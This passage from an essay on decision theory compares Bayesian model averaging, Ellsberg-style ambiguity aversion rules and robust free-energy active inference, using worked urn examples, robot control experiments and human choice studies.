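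The size of the world matters because it affects whether the agent can construct her single prior. One way to construct it is to start with snap judgements, ask what she would believe after each possible run of evidence, and revise the answers until they are consistent. When she later does Bayesian updating, she only has to look up an answer she has already worked out. She can consider every possible run of draws from an urn, but not everything that might happen in the next twenty years of her career.

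Even with an urn, the bettor's models can leave out a possible outcome. Suppose she draws a red ball, which both of her models give a probability of zero. Updating by Bayes' rule would then mean dividing zero by zero. She has to write a new list of models and give them new weights, and Savage's axioms include no rule for doing so.

So the charge is wrong about the first three levels, for which classical theory has a complete method, and right about the fourth.

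### Radical uncertainty and Friston's reply

John Kay and Mervyn King revived Knight's idea in their 2020 book *Radical Uncertainty*. They argue, for example, that nobody could have given a probability to the invention of the wheel before anyone had thought of it, because describing the event well enough to bet on it would have amounted to inventing the wheel.

*Conviction Narrative Theory* (Johnson, Bilovich and Tuckett, 2023) applies the term to situations where people cannot list the outcomes or assign probabilities to them. It proposes that people then find a story that makes sense of what they know, use it to imagine what an action would lead to, and act if the imagined future attracts them. The paper borrows examples from John Maynard Keynes, who in 1937 contrasted roulette with the price of copper twenty years ahead and wrote of the copper price, "We simply do not know."

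Friston responds to this theory in *Really radical?*, arguing that outcomes are known, because the agent observes them, but their causes may not be. The agent, he says, uses Bayesian inference to find the best causal explanation. To him, radical uncertainty therefore seems to be uncertainty about a model's structure, which an agent resolves by model selection. He considers this problem partly solved and offers two methods. Bayesian model reduction starts with an overly complicated model and removes the parts that the evidence does not support. Non-parametric Bayesian methods let the agent add new parts.

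Model reduction does not reach the fourth level, because it can find only models that the starting model already contains. The second method gets closer. A common version reserves a probability of α/(n + α) for a cause that the agent has not met before, where n is the number of cases so far and α is a number the modeller chooses. With α = 1, a bettor who has met nine travellers gives a one-in-ten chance to the tenth having a new reason for carrying an umbrella. A similar allowance for new colours would have prepared her for the red ball. But the modeller still has to decide beforehand what kinds of new cause are possible and what observations they would tend to produce. If the model treats travellers as independent of one another, it cannot represent the hypothesis that somebody is sending them all to mislead her, however many new reasons it adds.

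Friston's point about outcomes holds to some extent for perception. Whatever a person sees next will be a pattern of light on the retina, and one could in principle list all such patterns. But before the wheel was invented, that list would not have helped anyone predict carts, because a pattern's probability depends on the causes included in the model.

Johnson, Bilovich and Tuckett replied in *Narratives, Probabilities, and the Currency of Thought* that Friston seems to equate selecting a hypothesis with generating one. Selection needs candidates, and some process outside probabilistic reasoning has to supply them. They suggest that he may be thinking of abilities like vision and movement, which deal with a fairly stable world. Evolution can supply some of the candidates in those cases. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) describes natural selection as shaping the class of models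 available to an organism. But natural selection has not shaped models of the future price of copper in a comparable way. Friston and his co-authors call the specification of alternative models "an outstanding issue" in their work on the three-ball puzzle.

None of this shows that stories do better than probabilities. Greco (2023), in *The small world's problem is everyone's problem*, argues that Johnson and colleagues apply a double standard, because they fault probabilistic theories for failing on problems where nobody has narrowed down the possibilities but credit their own theory for its handling of problems where that narrowing has already been done. In their reply, Johnson and colleagues accept that they have no detailed account of where narratives come from, though they point to memory, causal rules of thumb, and stories people take from their families and societies.

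A separate dispute is whether people have probabilities at all for events like Keynes's. Savage's method of comparing bets would give a person a probability for the price of copper doubling, provided she answered consistently. Johnson and colleagues grant that she can find one event more plausible than another, as most people find another pandemic more plausible than faster-than-light travel. But they doubt that she has any numbers before someone presses her for them, and they expect numbers made up on the spot to have little to do with how she behaves. If her answers changed every time, she would have no stable probability to trade against utility at any exchange rate.

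### When every model is wrong

Suppose the urn holds 60 black balls, while the bettor still considers only her two models, with 20 and 80. Bayesian updating moves weight towards the model with the smaller KL divergence from the truth, but gives her no sign that both are wrong. The divergence is 0.105 nats for the 80-ball model and 0.382 for the 20-ball model, so the weight moves towards the 80-ball model.

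The odds in its favour grow quickly. Each black ball multiplies them by four, and each white ball divides them by four. After 100 draws with 60 black and 40 white, the odds are 4<sup>20</sup> to one, or about a trillion to one. She is practically certain that the next ball has an 80 per cent chance of being black, and would give up 0.8 units of utility for a ticket that is really worth 0.6. The same draws are about 4,700 times as probable under a model with 50 black balls as under the model she favours, but the 50-ball model was not on her list.

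If the urn really holds 50 black balls, her two models are equally wrong, yet chance runs of one colour still push the odds back and forth between them. After 100 draws, she has roughly a three-in-four chance of favouring one model or the other by at least 256 to one, and later draws may reverse her verdict.

An active inference agent is in the same position, because its measure of evidence also compares only the models it has. In the three-ball puzzle, Friston and his co-authors mention rules that depend on where the agent is looking, but they left these out of the 81. If one of them had been the true rule, the agent could still have reached odds of nine million to one in favour of a rule on its list.

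The bettor can discover the mistake by a check outside the updating. If the 80-ball model were right, 100 draws would give about 80 black balls, with a standard deviation of 4. She has drawn 60, five standard deviations too few. She learns that something is wrong but not what to believe instead. She might then allow any number of black balls from 0 to 100. After the same draws, this wider model gives black a probability of about 60 per cent. She has turned misspecification into uncertainty about a parameter, which averaging can handle. However, the wider model still assumes that nobody changes the contents between draws.

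There is no obvious point at which an agent should stop widening the set of models it considers. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues question the usual assumption, which they trace to Wald, that the correct model is somewhere on the agent's list. They quote the statistician George Box, who accepted that all models are wrong but thought it "inappropriate to be concerned about mice when there are tigers abroad". Some errors are too small to affect the decision. But Hansen and Marinacci (2016), in *Ambiguity Aversion and Model Misspecification*, warn that if an agent allows for too many ways of being wrong, little of value may be left to say about what it should do.

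Even for the bettor who is wrongly certain of the 80-ball model, a percentage point of probability adds as much to the value of her bet as it did before, because her error is in the probability and not in how she combines it with utility. The same holds if she averages over a hundred models that are all wrong. Active inference adds bonuses for entropy and information to such an average, but neither bonus measures how likely it is that all the models are wrong. To demand better odds because of that possibility, the bettor needs a different rule for valuing bets. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues propose one for economics, and Shafiei, Rodrigues and Russo (2026), in *Free-Energy Minimizing Policies Under Generative Model Ambiguity*, propose another for agents that minimise free energy. They say these agents' plans can be brittle when the generative model is wrong.

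## Choice by an agent that distrusts its model

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described choices in which many people seem to demand better odds because they distrust their models. He argued that they were not simply making a mistake.

### Two urns

One urn holds 50 black balls and 50 white ones. A second urn also holds 100 black and white balls, but in unknown proportions. A bettor picks an urn, draws a ball, and wins a prize with a utility of 1 if the ball is black. Most people pick the first urn.

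Ortega and colleagues point out that this choice alone is easy to explain, because a pessimist might think the losing colour is more common in the unknown urn. But suppose the rules change before the draw so that white wins, and the urns stay the same. The pessimist should now switch to the unknown urn, yet most people stay with the known one. Savage himself violated his own theory in this way.

No single prior fits both choices. Let p be the bettor's probability of drawing black from the unknown urn. If she prefers the known urn when black wins, p is less than 0.5. If she also prefers it when white wins, 1 − p is less than 0.5, so p is greater than 0.5. Averaging over the urn's possible contents doesn't remove the contradiction, because any set of weights gives a single p. A more curved utility function doesn't remove it either, because all the bets have the same two prizes.

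Ellsberg's other problem directly shows the conflict with the sure-thing principle. A single urn holds 30 red balls and 60 black or yellow balls in unknown proportions.

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Black | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Black or yellow | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Many people prefer red to black, but prefer "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". Within each pair, a yellow ball pays the same whichever bet they take, so under the principle it should not affect their choice. Without yellow, both choices are between red and black, yet these people favour red in the first and black in the second. Both of the bets they prefer have known odds, one third for red and two thirds for "black or yellow". Unlike the Allais choices, where people knew every probability, this pattern depends on probabilities they do not know.

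### Three rules that permit the choice

Suppose again that the bettor has two equally weighted models of the unknown urn, one with 20 black balls and one with 80. A bet on black is worth 0.2 under the first model and 0.8 under the second. The values are reversed for a bet on white. A bet on the known urn is worth 0.5 under both models.

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed maxmin expected utility in 1989. The agent has a set C of probability distributions instead of a single one, and values each option at its lowest expected utility over the set:

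$$V(f) = \min_{P\in C} E_P[u(f)]$$

If C contains every chance of black from 0.2 to 0.8, a bet on either colour from the unknown urn is worth 0.2. C does not have to contain every logically possible chance. If it runs only from 0.4 to 0.6, the bettor values either bet at 0.4.

Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the rule from axioms. They kept the independence axiom only for mixtures with an option that is worth the same under every distribution. They also assumed that the agent never dislikes hedging. Tossing a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on is a hedge, because it gives a one-half chance of winning whatever the urn contains. The maxmin bettor therefore values this mixture at 0.5, although she values each bet alone at only 0.2.

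Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji took a less drastic approach in 2005. Their smooth ambiguity rule works out the expected utility V<sub>m</sub> under each model m, passes it through a curve φ, and averages the results with the model weights w<sub>m</sub>:

$$V(f) = \varphi^{-1}\Big(\sum_m w_m\,\varphi(V_m)\Big)$$

Undoing the curve at the end returns the answer to the scale of utility. If φ is a straight line, this is ordinary model averaging. If φ bends downwards, as a risk-averse person's utility of money does, the agent dislikes expected utilities that vary between models. With a square-root curve, a bet on either colour from the unknown urn is worth 0.45. The weights describe what the bettor believes and the curve describes how much she minds not knowing, whereas maxmin combines both in the set C.

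Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent took the third rule from robust control, the branch of engineering that designs controllers to cope with errors in their models. Their agent has one reference distribution Q and imagines an opponent who can replace it with a worse distribution P, at a price:

$$V(f) = \min_P \big\{E_P[u(f)] + \theta\,D_{KL}[P\,\|\,Q]\big\}$$

These are called multiplier preferences, after the multiplier θ. A large θ puts a heavy penalty on moving away from Q, so the agent trusts its reference model. Fabio Maccheroni, Marinacci and Aldo Rustichini showed in 2006 that multiplier preferences and maxmin are both variational preferences, a family that allows any suitable penalty for moving to P. For maxmin, the penalty is zero inside the set C and infinite outside it.

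### The value of a bet under distrust

The imaginary opponent can also change the weights on the bettor's models, leaving the models themselves alone. Suppose he replaces her weights w with new weights P, and the bet's value becomes

$$F(P) = \sum_m P_m V_m - \frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_m P_m \ln\frac{P_m}{w_m}$$

where α is negative and plays the part of −1/θ. This is the objective of information-theoretic bounded rationality with models in place of outcomes. To find its lowest value, define

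$$P^*_m = \frac{w_m e^{\alpha V_m}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_m w_m e^{\alpha V_m}$$

Taking logarithms gives V<sub>m</sub> = (1/α)[ln(P*<sub>m</sub>/w<sub>m</sub>) + ln Z]. Substituting this into F leaves

$$F(P) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\ln Z - \frac{1}{\alpha}D_{KL}[P\,\|\,P^*]$$

Because α is negative, the last term adds something to the value unless P equals P*. The opponent therefore chooses P*, and the certainty equivalent of the bet is

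$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\sum_m w_m e^{\alpha V_m}$$

This is also the smooth ambiguity rule with the curve φ(V) = −e<sup>αV</sup>. With α = −2, the two exponentials for the unknown urn are e<sup>−0.4</sup> = 0.670 and e<sup>−1.6</sup> = 0.202. Their average is 0.436, whose logarithm is −0.830, and dividing by −2 gives 0.415. A bet on white has the same two values with the same weights, so it is also worth 0.415. The bettor prefers the known urn for both colours because a bet on it is worth 0.5 under both models.

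The agent can make these choices, even though the proof shows that no single prior fits them, because the opponent's weights depend on her bet. He puts 77 per cent of the weight on the model with 20 black balls when she bets on black, and on the model with 80 when she bets on white.

| α | Value of the unknown urn |
|---|---|
| −∞ | 0.200 (the minimum) |
| −10 | 0.269 |
| −2 | 0.415 |
| 0 | 0.500 (the mean) |
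| 2 | 0.585 |
| 10 | 0.731 |
| +∞ | 0.800 (the maximum) |

As α falls towards minus infinity, the exponential term for the lowest value outgrows the others, so taking the logarithm and dividing by α recovers that value. As α rises towards plus infinity, the formula gives the highest value in the same way. When α is near zero, the formula is approximately the mean plus α/2 times the variance between models. A positive α describes an agent who expects the unknown to turn out well. Ortega and colleagues suggest that this could happen if she knew and trusted the person who had set up the experiment.

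They give a version of Ellsberg's problem with equal weights on all 101 possible contents and a negative α only for the choice of contents. With α = −2, a bet on either colour from the unknown urn is then worth 0.418. However, their tree puts the contents before the bet, so the agent's choice can depend on contents she has not seen. The calculation here puts the bet first, as in the experiment.

#### Two layers of uncertainty

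The formula gives a different result if the bettor applies it to outcomes. Either urn then offers an even chance of a utility of 0 or 1, and with α = −2 both are worth

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\big(0.5 + 0.5\,e^{-2}\big) = 0.283$$

She is an expected utility maximiser with a more curved utility function, so she is more cautious than before but has no preference between the urns. Applying the formula twice with the same α, first to the outcomes within each model and then to the models, changes nothing because the two steps combine into one. Both urns are again worth 0.283.

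The bettor therefore prefers the known urn because she treats two layers of uncertainty differently. She averages over the draw from an urn with given contents, but she is pessimistic about what those contents are. Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini's version of multiplier preferences makes a similar division, because the opponent can change only the unknown odds. If the reference distribution gives the unknown urn an even chance of black and θ is one half, that urn is worth 0.283 and the known one 0.5.

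#### The exchange rate

A rule of this kind supports the trade-off claim that a percentage point no longer has a fixed value when an agent is uncertain about its model.

| Weight on the 80-ball model | Value with averaging | Value with α = −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.200 |
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.296 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.415 |
| 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.571 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.800 |

The averaging bettor gains 0.006 from each percentage point of probability that the better model is right. The distrustful bettor gains about 0.0035 from the first point and 0.0116 from the last, so removing her final doubt about that model is worth more than three times as much to her as first allowing that it might be right.

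A change in a known probability still changes the value of a bet at a fixed rate. If somebody replaces one white ball with a black one, so that the two models become 21 and 81 black balls, the value of a bet on black rises by exactly 0.01. The rate varies only for changes in the weights on models, and it stops varying if α is zero or only one model is left. Active inference's entropy bonus, by contrast, makes the rate vary even when the agent knows every probability.

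The discount also depends on the unit of utility, because α multiplies utility. If the prize were worth 2, the known urn would be worth 1 and the unknown urn 0.703, so the gap would grow from 0.085 to 0.297. Under maxmin, all the values would double.

### Robust free energy

Gottwald and Braun distinguish this use of free energy, as a rule for choosing under model uncertainty or with limited resources, from active inference, which treats choice as inference. *Distributionally Robust Free Energy Principle for Decision-Making* (Shafiei, Jesawada and colleagues, including Friston, *Nature Communications*, 2025) extends active inference to agents that distrust their models.

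Their agent has a trained model p̄, which predicts what each action will lead to. It also has a reference distribution q, which can encode its goal much as a preference distribution does, and a cost c for each state. An ordinary agent of this type would score an action by its free energy under the trained model. The robust agent considers every model p within a certain KL divergence η of the trained one, and scores the action by the worst free energy among them:

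$$W(u) = \max_{p:\;D_{KL}[p\,\|\,\bar p]\,\le\,\eta(u)} \big\{D_{KL}[p\,\|\,q] + E_p[c]\big\}$$

The limit η, called the radius of ambiguity, can vary with the action and the situation. The agent chooses action u with probability proportional to e<sup>−W(u)</sup>, multiplied by any prior tendency to take that action and reduced by any cost of the action itself. If the agent plans several steps ahead, it works backwards from the last step, and c includes the cost of later steps.

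Searching through every model within the radius looks impossible, since there are infinitely many. Shafiei and colleagues show that the agent needs only the worst free energy, not the model that produces it, and that it can find this by adjusting a single number λ:

$$W = \eta + \min_{\lambda\ge 0}\Big\{\lambda\eta + \lambda\ln E_{\bar p}\big[e^{X/\lambda}\big]\Big\}, \qquad X = \ln\frac{\bar p}{q} + c$$

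The term λ ln E[e<sup>X/λ</sup>] is the same certainty equivalent applied to a cost, with 1/λ in place of α. Here the modeller fixes the radius, and minimising over λ determines the corresponding strength of the pessimism, which a modeller using multiplier preferences would fix directly.

Suppose the bettor's preference distribution puts 0.9 on winning and 0.1 on losing, and nothing else counts against either urn. The known urn has a radius of zero and a risk term of 0.511 nats. For the unknown urn, her trained model predicts an even chance of either colour, but she allows a radius of 0.1 nats, which includes chances of winning as low as 0.28. At 0.28, the risk term is 1.094 nats. If these are her only options and she has no prior tendency towards either, she picks the known urn with probability 0.64, whichever colour wins. If both urns had a radius of zero, the probability would be 0.5.

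The radius covers some errors that averaging over a fixed list of models misses. The bettor became practically certain that an urn held 80 black balls when it really held 60. A radius of 0.105 nats around the 80-ball model just includes the 60-ball model. If she valued each bet at its lowest expected utility within that radius, she would value a bet on black at 0.6, which is correct. But her distrust would also lower her value for a bet on white from the 0.2 given by her trusted model to 0.04, further from its true value of 0.4.

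No finite radius prepares her for a red ball, because her model gives red zero probability and any model that gives it a positive probability is infinitely far from hers in KL divergence.

### The rovers and the Ant

Shafiei and colleagues tested the method on small wheeled rovers in the Robotarium, a remote-access laboratory with real robots and a simulator. A rover had to cross a 3 by 2 metre arena to a goal without hitting obstacles. It learned how it moved from deliberately faulty data, in which each recorded position was off by about a tenth of the rover's distance from the arena's centre.

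The robust agent reached the goal in every simulated run, and also on a real rover. Without the radius, a free energy agent with the same faulty model hit obstacles unless the shortest path was clear. Letting it plan as far as 50 steps ahead did not help.

The agent failed partly because it trusted a faulty model and partly because of how its costs were scaled. Shafiei and colleagues explain that the divergence from the goal was so much larger than the cost of the obstacles that the agent practically ignored the obstacles. A designer might have fixed that by rescaling the costs. But the faulty model did matter, because the agent reached the goal with a radius of zero when the researchers gave it an accurate model.

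The robust agent was also compared with maximum diffusion, a method that encourages an agent to spread out over many states. The success of maximum diffusion depended heavily on its settings. It succeeded at most half the time when looking two steps ahead, but 100 per cent of the time with one combination of a longer horizon and enough samples. When well tuned, it could therefore cope with the faulty model too, although the robust agent did so while looking only one step ahead.

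More distrust did not always make the rover safer. When Shafiei and colleagues raised the radius by 50 per cent and removed a cap on its size, the rover drove into an obstacle. They had made the radius grow with the rover's distance from its goal. Once the radius is large enough, the rest of the agent's score no longer depends on it, and differences in the radius outweigh everything else, including the obstacles. The rover therefore headed for the goal, where it trusted its model most, even though the obstacle was in the way. Shafiei and colleagues describe this as giving up physical safety to avoid being wrong about the model. They changed the radius and the cap together, so the 50 per cent increase might not have caused the crash by itself.

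Another, harder task used a simulated four-legged robot called the Ant, which had to move forward for 1,000 steps. A run ended early if, for example, the robot's body sank too low. Each method had 30 runs.

| Method | Runs that ended early |
|---|---|
| Robust free energy | None |
| Free energy with no radius | 6% |
| Maximum diffusion | 20% |
| Path-integral control (samples many possible action sequences) | 23% |

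The robust agent also earned the highest average reward. Its advantage over the last two methods is substantial, but a 6 per cent failure rate over 30 runs is about two failures, and the difference between two failures and none could easily be due to chance.

In both tests, the radius carried information about the task, because it was smaller near the rover's goal and when the Ant was moving forward at the right speed. Since the agent avoids a large radius, this also pushed it towards success. Measuring how much of the benefit comes from distrust would require a radius that depends only on how poor the model is in each situation.

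### Curiosity against caution

Shafiei and colleagues know of no earlier free energy account that handles this kind of model uncertainty, and they add that the ambiguity term does not measure doubt about the model. This is strong evidence that active inference did not already include distrust of the model. Under suitable conditions, their method reduces to minimising expected free energy when the radius is zero, so ordinary active inference is a special case of the robust theory.

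Economists had made the same kind of addition to expected utility decades earlier. Expected utility and active inference can both be extended in much the same way to describe an agent that distrusts its model, so distrust gives no reason to prefer one theory to the other.

Distrust also conflicts with active inference's novelty term, which favours the unfamiliar situations that a robust agent often avoids. Adding the 0.193 nats of information from a draw raises the value of the unknown urn from 0.5 to 0.693, whereas the distrustful bettor values it at 0.415. With both adjustments and utility in nats, she would value it at 0.608. The novelty term would therefore outweigh her distrust unless α were below about −6.2.

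Shafiei and colleagues acknowledge that people often prefer certainty but also look for novelty. Looking for novelty is reasonable if the bettor will draw from the unknown urn again, but not if she will draw only once. Robustness, by contrast, works less well when decisions repeat, because an agent that avoids everything unfamiliar may never collect the data that would let it trust its model more. In the experiments by Shafiei and colleagues, the designer supplied the radius, and they leave a method for learning it to future work.

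Jesawada, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-Based Robust Control*, try to separate exploration from robustness by having their agent explore while it learns in a simulator and guard against model error when it acts. The agent replaces the reference distribution with a flattened version of the trained model's predictions, which encourages it to explore more widely, but still plans for the worst case among models within a set radius. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, it reached the goal in 18 of 20 test runs, compared with 6 of 20 for maximum diffusion alone. It also controlled a real robot arm without further tuning.

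With the arm they varied the radius directly, running five trials at each setting.

| Radius, as a multiple of the default | Trials that succeeded | Average cost, relative to the default |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 of 5 | 1.87 |
| 0.5 | 5 of 5 | 1.01 |
| 1 | 5 of 5 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 4 of 5 | 1.24 |
| 100 | 3 of 5 | 9.50 |
| 1,000 | 1 of 5 | 56.8 |
| 2,000 | 0 of 5 | 148 |

Some distrust made the arm more efficient, but it succeeded every time even with none. With a very large radius, it prioritized its goal so heavily that it stopped responding to obstacles, much as the rover had. Jesawada and colleagues divide the work between the simulator and the real world. An agent that has to learn while acting in the real world cannot divide it that way.

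### The Bayesian objection

Many Bayesians regard the preference for known urns as a mistake, even if economists can write down a rule that produces it. In a 1961 reply to Ellsberg, Howard Raiffa pointed out that someone who is offered the unknown urn and can choose the winning colour can toss a fair coin, then bet on black if it lands heads and white if it lands tails. The chance of winning is then one half whatever the urn contains, so the unknown urn cannot be worse than the known one.

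Before the toss, the distrustful bettor agrees with Raiffa, because the plan is worth 0.5 to her under both models. After the coin lands, she holds an ordinary bet on one colour, worth 0.415 to her, and would pay up to 0.085 to exchange it for the known urn. If she can't commit herself to keeping the bet, the coin doesn't help. Nor does it help when somebody else has fixed the colour, just as a farmer who loses her crop if it rains can't use a coin to choose which weather would harm it.

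The same change of mind can make her avoid free information. Suppose a ticket wins if a hidden coin shows heads and the ball is black, or if the coin shows tails and the ball is white. She values the ticket at 0.5 and would refuse to exchange it for a certain 0.45. If she sees the coin first, the ticket becomes a bet on one colour, which she values at less than 0.45, so she accepts the exchange. She would therefore pay up to 0.05 beforehand not to see the coin. By Good's theorem, an expected utility maximiser would never pay to avoid free information.

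Defenders of ambiguity aversion can give the same replies as defenders of other agents who violate independence, such as that the agent should stick to her original plan, and these replies have the same drawbacks. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein argued in 2009 that ambiguity-averse behaviour is too strange for a theory of rational choice. They suggested that people who prefer the known urn are misapplying a sensible habit from ordinary life, where the person offering a bet often knows more about it than the person taking it.

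The bettor would pay at most 0.415 for a ticket on black and the same for one on white, though the two together are certain to pay 1. A dealer who gave her both tickets could not buy them back separately for 0.83. Holding both makes her safe under either model, and selling one would expose her, so she would ask at least 0.585 for the first ticket and 0.415 for the second, which adds up to 1. The dealer can profit only if she values each ticket as though she did not own the other.

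The central Bayesian argument is that the axioms describe consistency, and that someone with no reason to favour either colour should give each a probability of one half. Gilboa and Schmeidler, writing with Andrew Postlewaite in 2009, reply that a rational belief needs some basis as well as consistency, so a person with no grounds for any particular probability may be more reasonable to admit it than to pick a number to satisfy Savage's axioms. A Bayesian can respond that the person has to act anyway, and that a set of distributions or a radius needs justifying just as much as a prior does. The rover's crash illustrates the problem, since the outcome depended on a radius that nobody had estimated from data.

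The robot experiments do not settle the dispute, because none of the competing methods averaged over several models. A Bayesian designer could have given the rover a second model, in which the recorded positions were a tenth too far from the centre, and had it average over both. The rover might then have avoided the obstacles without considering a worst case.

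## What experiments on human choice show

The entropy term in active inference gives people a reason to like varied outcomes even when they know the odds. Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2015), in *Evidence for surprise minimization over value maximization in choice behavior*, tested for this preference with snacks. They asked 20 students in Salzburg not to eat for at least three and a half hours, had them rate 18 snacks, and kept the six in the middle of each student's ranking. On each of 300 trials, a student chose between two options containing one to four different snacks. At the end, the experimenters picked one trial at random and gave the student one snack from the option chosen on that trial, with each snack equally likely.

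In half the trials, the two options had similar average ratings but different numbers of snacks. An expected utility maximiser would choose between these options almost at random, whereas an active inference agent would favour the one with more snacks.

### Variety in snacks and colours

Schwartenbeck and colleagues first predicted each choice from the options' expected utility, the variance of that utility, and their entropy. Including the variance made the comparison fair to economic accounts of choice, because some people seek variable outcomes and others avoid them. Entropy had a significant positive effect for 14 students and a significant negative effect for three. A group analysis gave a probability of 0.99 that the model with entropy was more common among the students than the model without it. But students who avoided high-entropy options also counted in favour of that model, because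 entropy helped to predict their choices too.

They then compared an active inference model with the same model without its entropy term. For both versions, they estimated a separate utility for every snack from the student's choices. Kuhn's complaint that such comparisons give the expected utility agent only a linear utility function therefore does not apply here. The table shows the total Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which measures fit and penalises extra parameters. Scores closer to zero are better.

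| | Active inference | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Precision estimated for each student | −4,680 | −4,957 |
| Precision fixed at 4 for everyone | −5,171 | −5,167 |

With a separate precision for each student, active inference fitted 15 students better and expected utility fitted five better. Active inference led by 276 points overall. One student accounted for about two thirds of that lead, but active inference would still lead by 95 points without that student.

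The lead disappears when everyone has the same precision, perhaps because the model then implies a very strong taste for variety. Four equally liked snacks have an entropy of ln 4, so at a precision of 4 the agent should choose them over a single snack it likes as much with odds of 4<sup>4</sup>, or 256, to one. Even at a precision of 2, the lowest value the fitting allowed, the odds are 16 to one, so the model cannot describe a mild taste for variety. The fitted preferences also look too strong. For nine students, at least one snack reached the lower limit of −10, which makes it 22,000 times less preferred than a snack at zero, even though the experimenters had left out snacks that students strongly disliked.

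Schwartenbeck and colleagues also picked out trials in which the fitted active inference model clearly favoured one option and the expected utility model did not. Students chose that option 75 per cent of the time. The models had already been fitted to these same choices, so the result is not independent evidence.

A bigger problem is that entropy in this experiment was always the logarithm of the number of snacks. Students would also have chosen the larger options if they added up the snacks' appeal instead of averaging it, judged each option by its best snack, or just liked a fuller picture.

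A second experiment, with 19 people, has the same problem. It replaced the snacks with colours, and after each choice the participant saw a square in one of the colours from the chosen option for four seconds. People again favoured options with more colours. Schwartenbeck and colleagues regard this as outside classical economics because the colours had no explicit utility. But people can prefer looking at some things over others, and they may want some variety over 180 trials.

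Schwartenbeck and colleagues accept that a utility model could include a taste for entropy, but they object that an economist would be adding it ad hoc, while active inference requires it. *Cooperation and Social Rules Emerging From the Principle of Surprise Minimization* (2021) presents the result as extending utility maximisation rather than opposing it. If active inference does require the taste, the three students who avoided variety are evidence against it. Sumiya and Katahira (2020) propose the reverse effect in *Surprise Acts as a Reducer of Outcome Value in Human Reinforcement Learning*. In their model, surprise lowers an outcome's value whether the outcome is better or worse than expected, so people avoid options that often surprise them.

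### Paying for information

In *The Neural Correlates of Novelty and Variability in Human Decision-Making*, Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2025) studied the value people place on information. Twenty-five participants played 120 rounds of a game in which they collected apples for money, while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity (EEG). A safe path always gave six apples. A risky path gave between 0 and 12, with an average of 9.6 in a good context and 2.4 in a bad one. The context changed at random, and in some rounds participants could pay a ranger one apple to find out which context they were in.

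Participants usually asked the ranger. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign of exploration, but someone who cared only about apples and knew the averages would ask too. Without the ranger, either path gives six apples on average. Asking the ranger reveals the context, so a participant can take the risky path in the good context and the safe path in the bad one. This averages 7.8 apples, or 6.8 after giving up one apple to ask.

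When participants did not know the context, they chose the two paths about equally often. The number of apples on the risky path has an entropy of 1.52 nats, so the taste for variety seen in the snack experiment should have drawn people towards that path. Risk aversion may have cancelled that taste, but this task cannot separate the two effects.

Active inference had a better BIC than two reinforcement learning models, which use past rewards to learn which actions to take. It had five free parameters, while the other models had two and three, but BIC penalises extra parameters. The comparison was still unfair because neither of the other models had a parameter for an exploration bonus. The result therefore suggests that an exploration bonus improves the fit, but it doesn't show that the bonus is the one active inference specifies. An expected utility maximiser that planned for all 120 rounds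 would also explore early.

The winning model was also less constrained than active inference. Zhang and colleagues gave separate weights to reward, information about hidden states and information about the model's parameters. The weight on reward only sets the unit of utility. But both kinds of information are measured in nats, so under active inference they should have the same weight. A model with those two weights set equal would have tested the theory more strictly.

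In the public reviews of *The Neural Correlates of Novelty and Variability in Human Decision-Making*, one reviewer pointed out that an earlier draft had mislabelled the two kinds of information gain as reductions in risk and ambiguity. The usual terms are salience (for information about states) and novelty (for information about parameters). Another reviewer asked to see the model's predictions next to the participants' choices. The predictions matched the choices well, except that participants still sometimes took the risky path in the bad context late in the game, which the model did not predict.

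The same reviewer rejected Zhang and colleagues' reason for not correcting for multiple comparisons in their brain data. After they did, some of the significant brain regions changed, but they still found that brain activity during choices tracked expected free energy more closely than reward alone. However, we would expect something similar under any theory in which people value both reward and information.

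### Unknown odds

Neither of these studies isolates distrust of a model, since the students knew the odds of their snacks and the apple collectors could learn theirs. *Decision-Making under Ambiguity Is Modulated by Visual Framing* (Grau-Moya, Ortega and Braun, 2016) came closer with a version of Ellsberg's urns. Sixteen people chose between an urn they knew to be half red and half blue and one with an unknown mixture, from which they saw a sample of 0 to 100 balls. If the computer then drew a blue ball, they had to push a handle against a resisting force. In the most informative trials, the sample contained equal numbers of red and blue balls.

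When participants saw no balls from the unknown urn, 13 of the 16 significantly preferred the known urn. This preference weakened as they saw more balls. Grau-Moya and colleagues explained the pattern with the certainty equivalent that describes the distrustful bettor, applied to the unknown urn's contents. It fitted the choices significantly better than expected utility did (p < 0.01). As with Ellsberg's urns, a curved utility function could not have improved expected utility's fit.

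However, a different prior could have helped explain these choices. Blue was always the bad colour in this task, so a participant who suspected that the unknown urn held more blue balls would have avoided it even without any aversion to ambiguity. If she started as if she had already seen one blue ball from an urn whose possible mixtures were all equally likely, her probability of drawing red would be 33 per cent with no sample, 46 per cent after five balls of each colour and almost 50 per cent after fifty of each. Her preference for the known urn would therefore also weaken as the sample grew.

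Grau-Moya and colleagues fitted a model with an adjustable prior, as a version of Gilboa and Schmeidler's maxmin rule. Its BIC was slightly worse, at 8,165 against 8,139 (lower is better), but it had three parameters per person instead of two. If BIC penalized the extra parameter once per participant, the penalty was about 102 points (16 × ln 600). That is more than the 26-point gap, so the model with the adjustable prior would have fitted the choices better before the penalty.

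The same 16 people also chose between two targets to hit, one fully visible and one partly or wholly hidden. Thirteen of them significantly preferred the wholly hidden target. Eleven people avoided the unknown urn but preferred the hidden target. In a second experiment, which used the same pictures but had a computer draw the result, most people still preferred the hidden option. The way the experimenters displayed the uncertainty therefore mattered more than whether the outcome depended on the person's skill.

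In a control experiment, 25 people chose between the bars under two rules, one favoring longer bars and the other shorter bars. They mostly preferred partly hidden bars under both rules, which no single belief about the bars' length can explain. They preferred completely hidden bars when longer was better and avoided them when shorter was better, as if they believed that hidden bars were long. The model could not reproduce both patterns.

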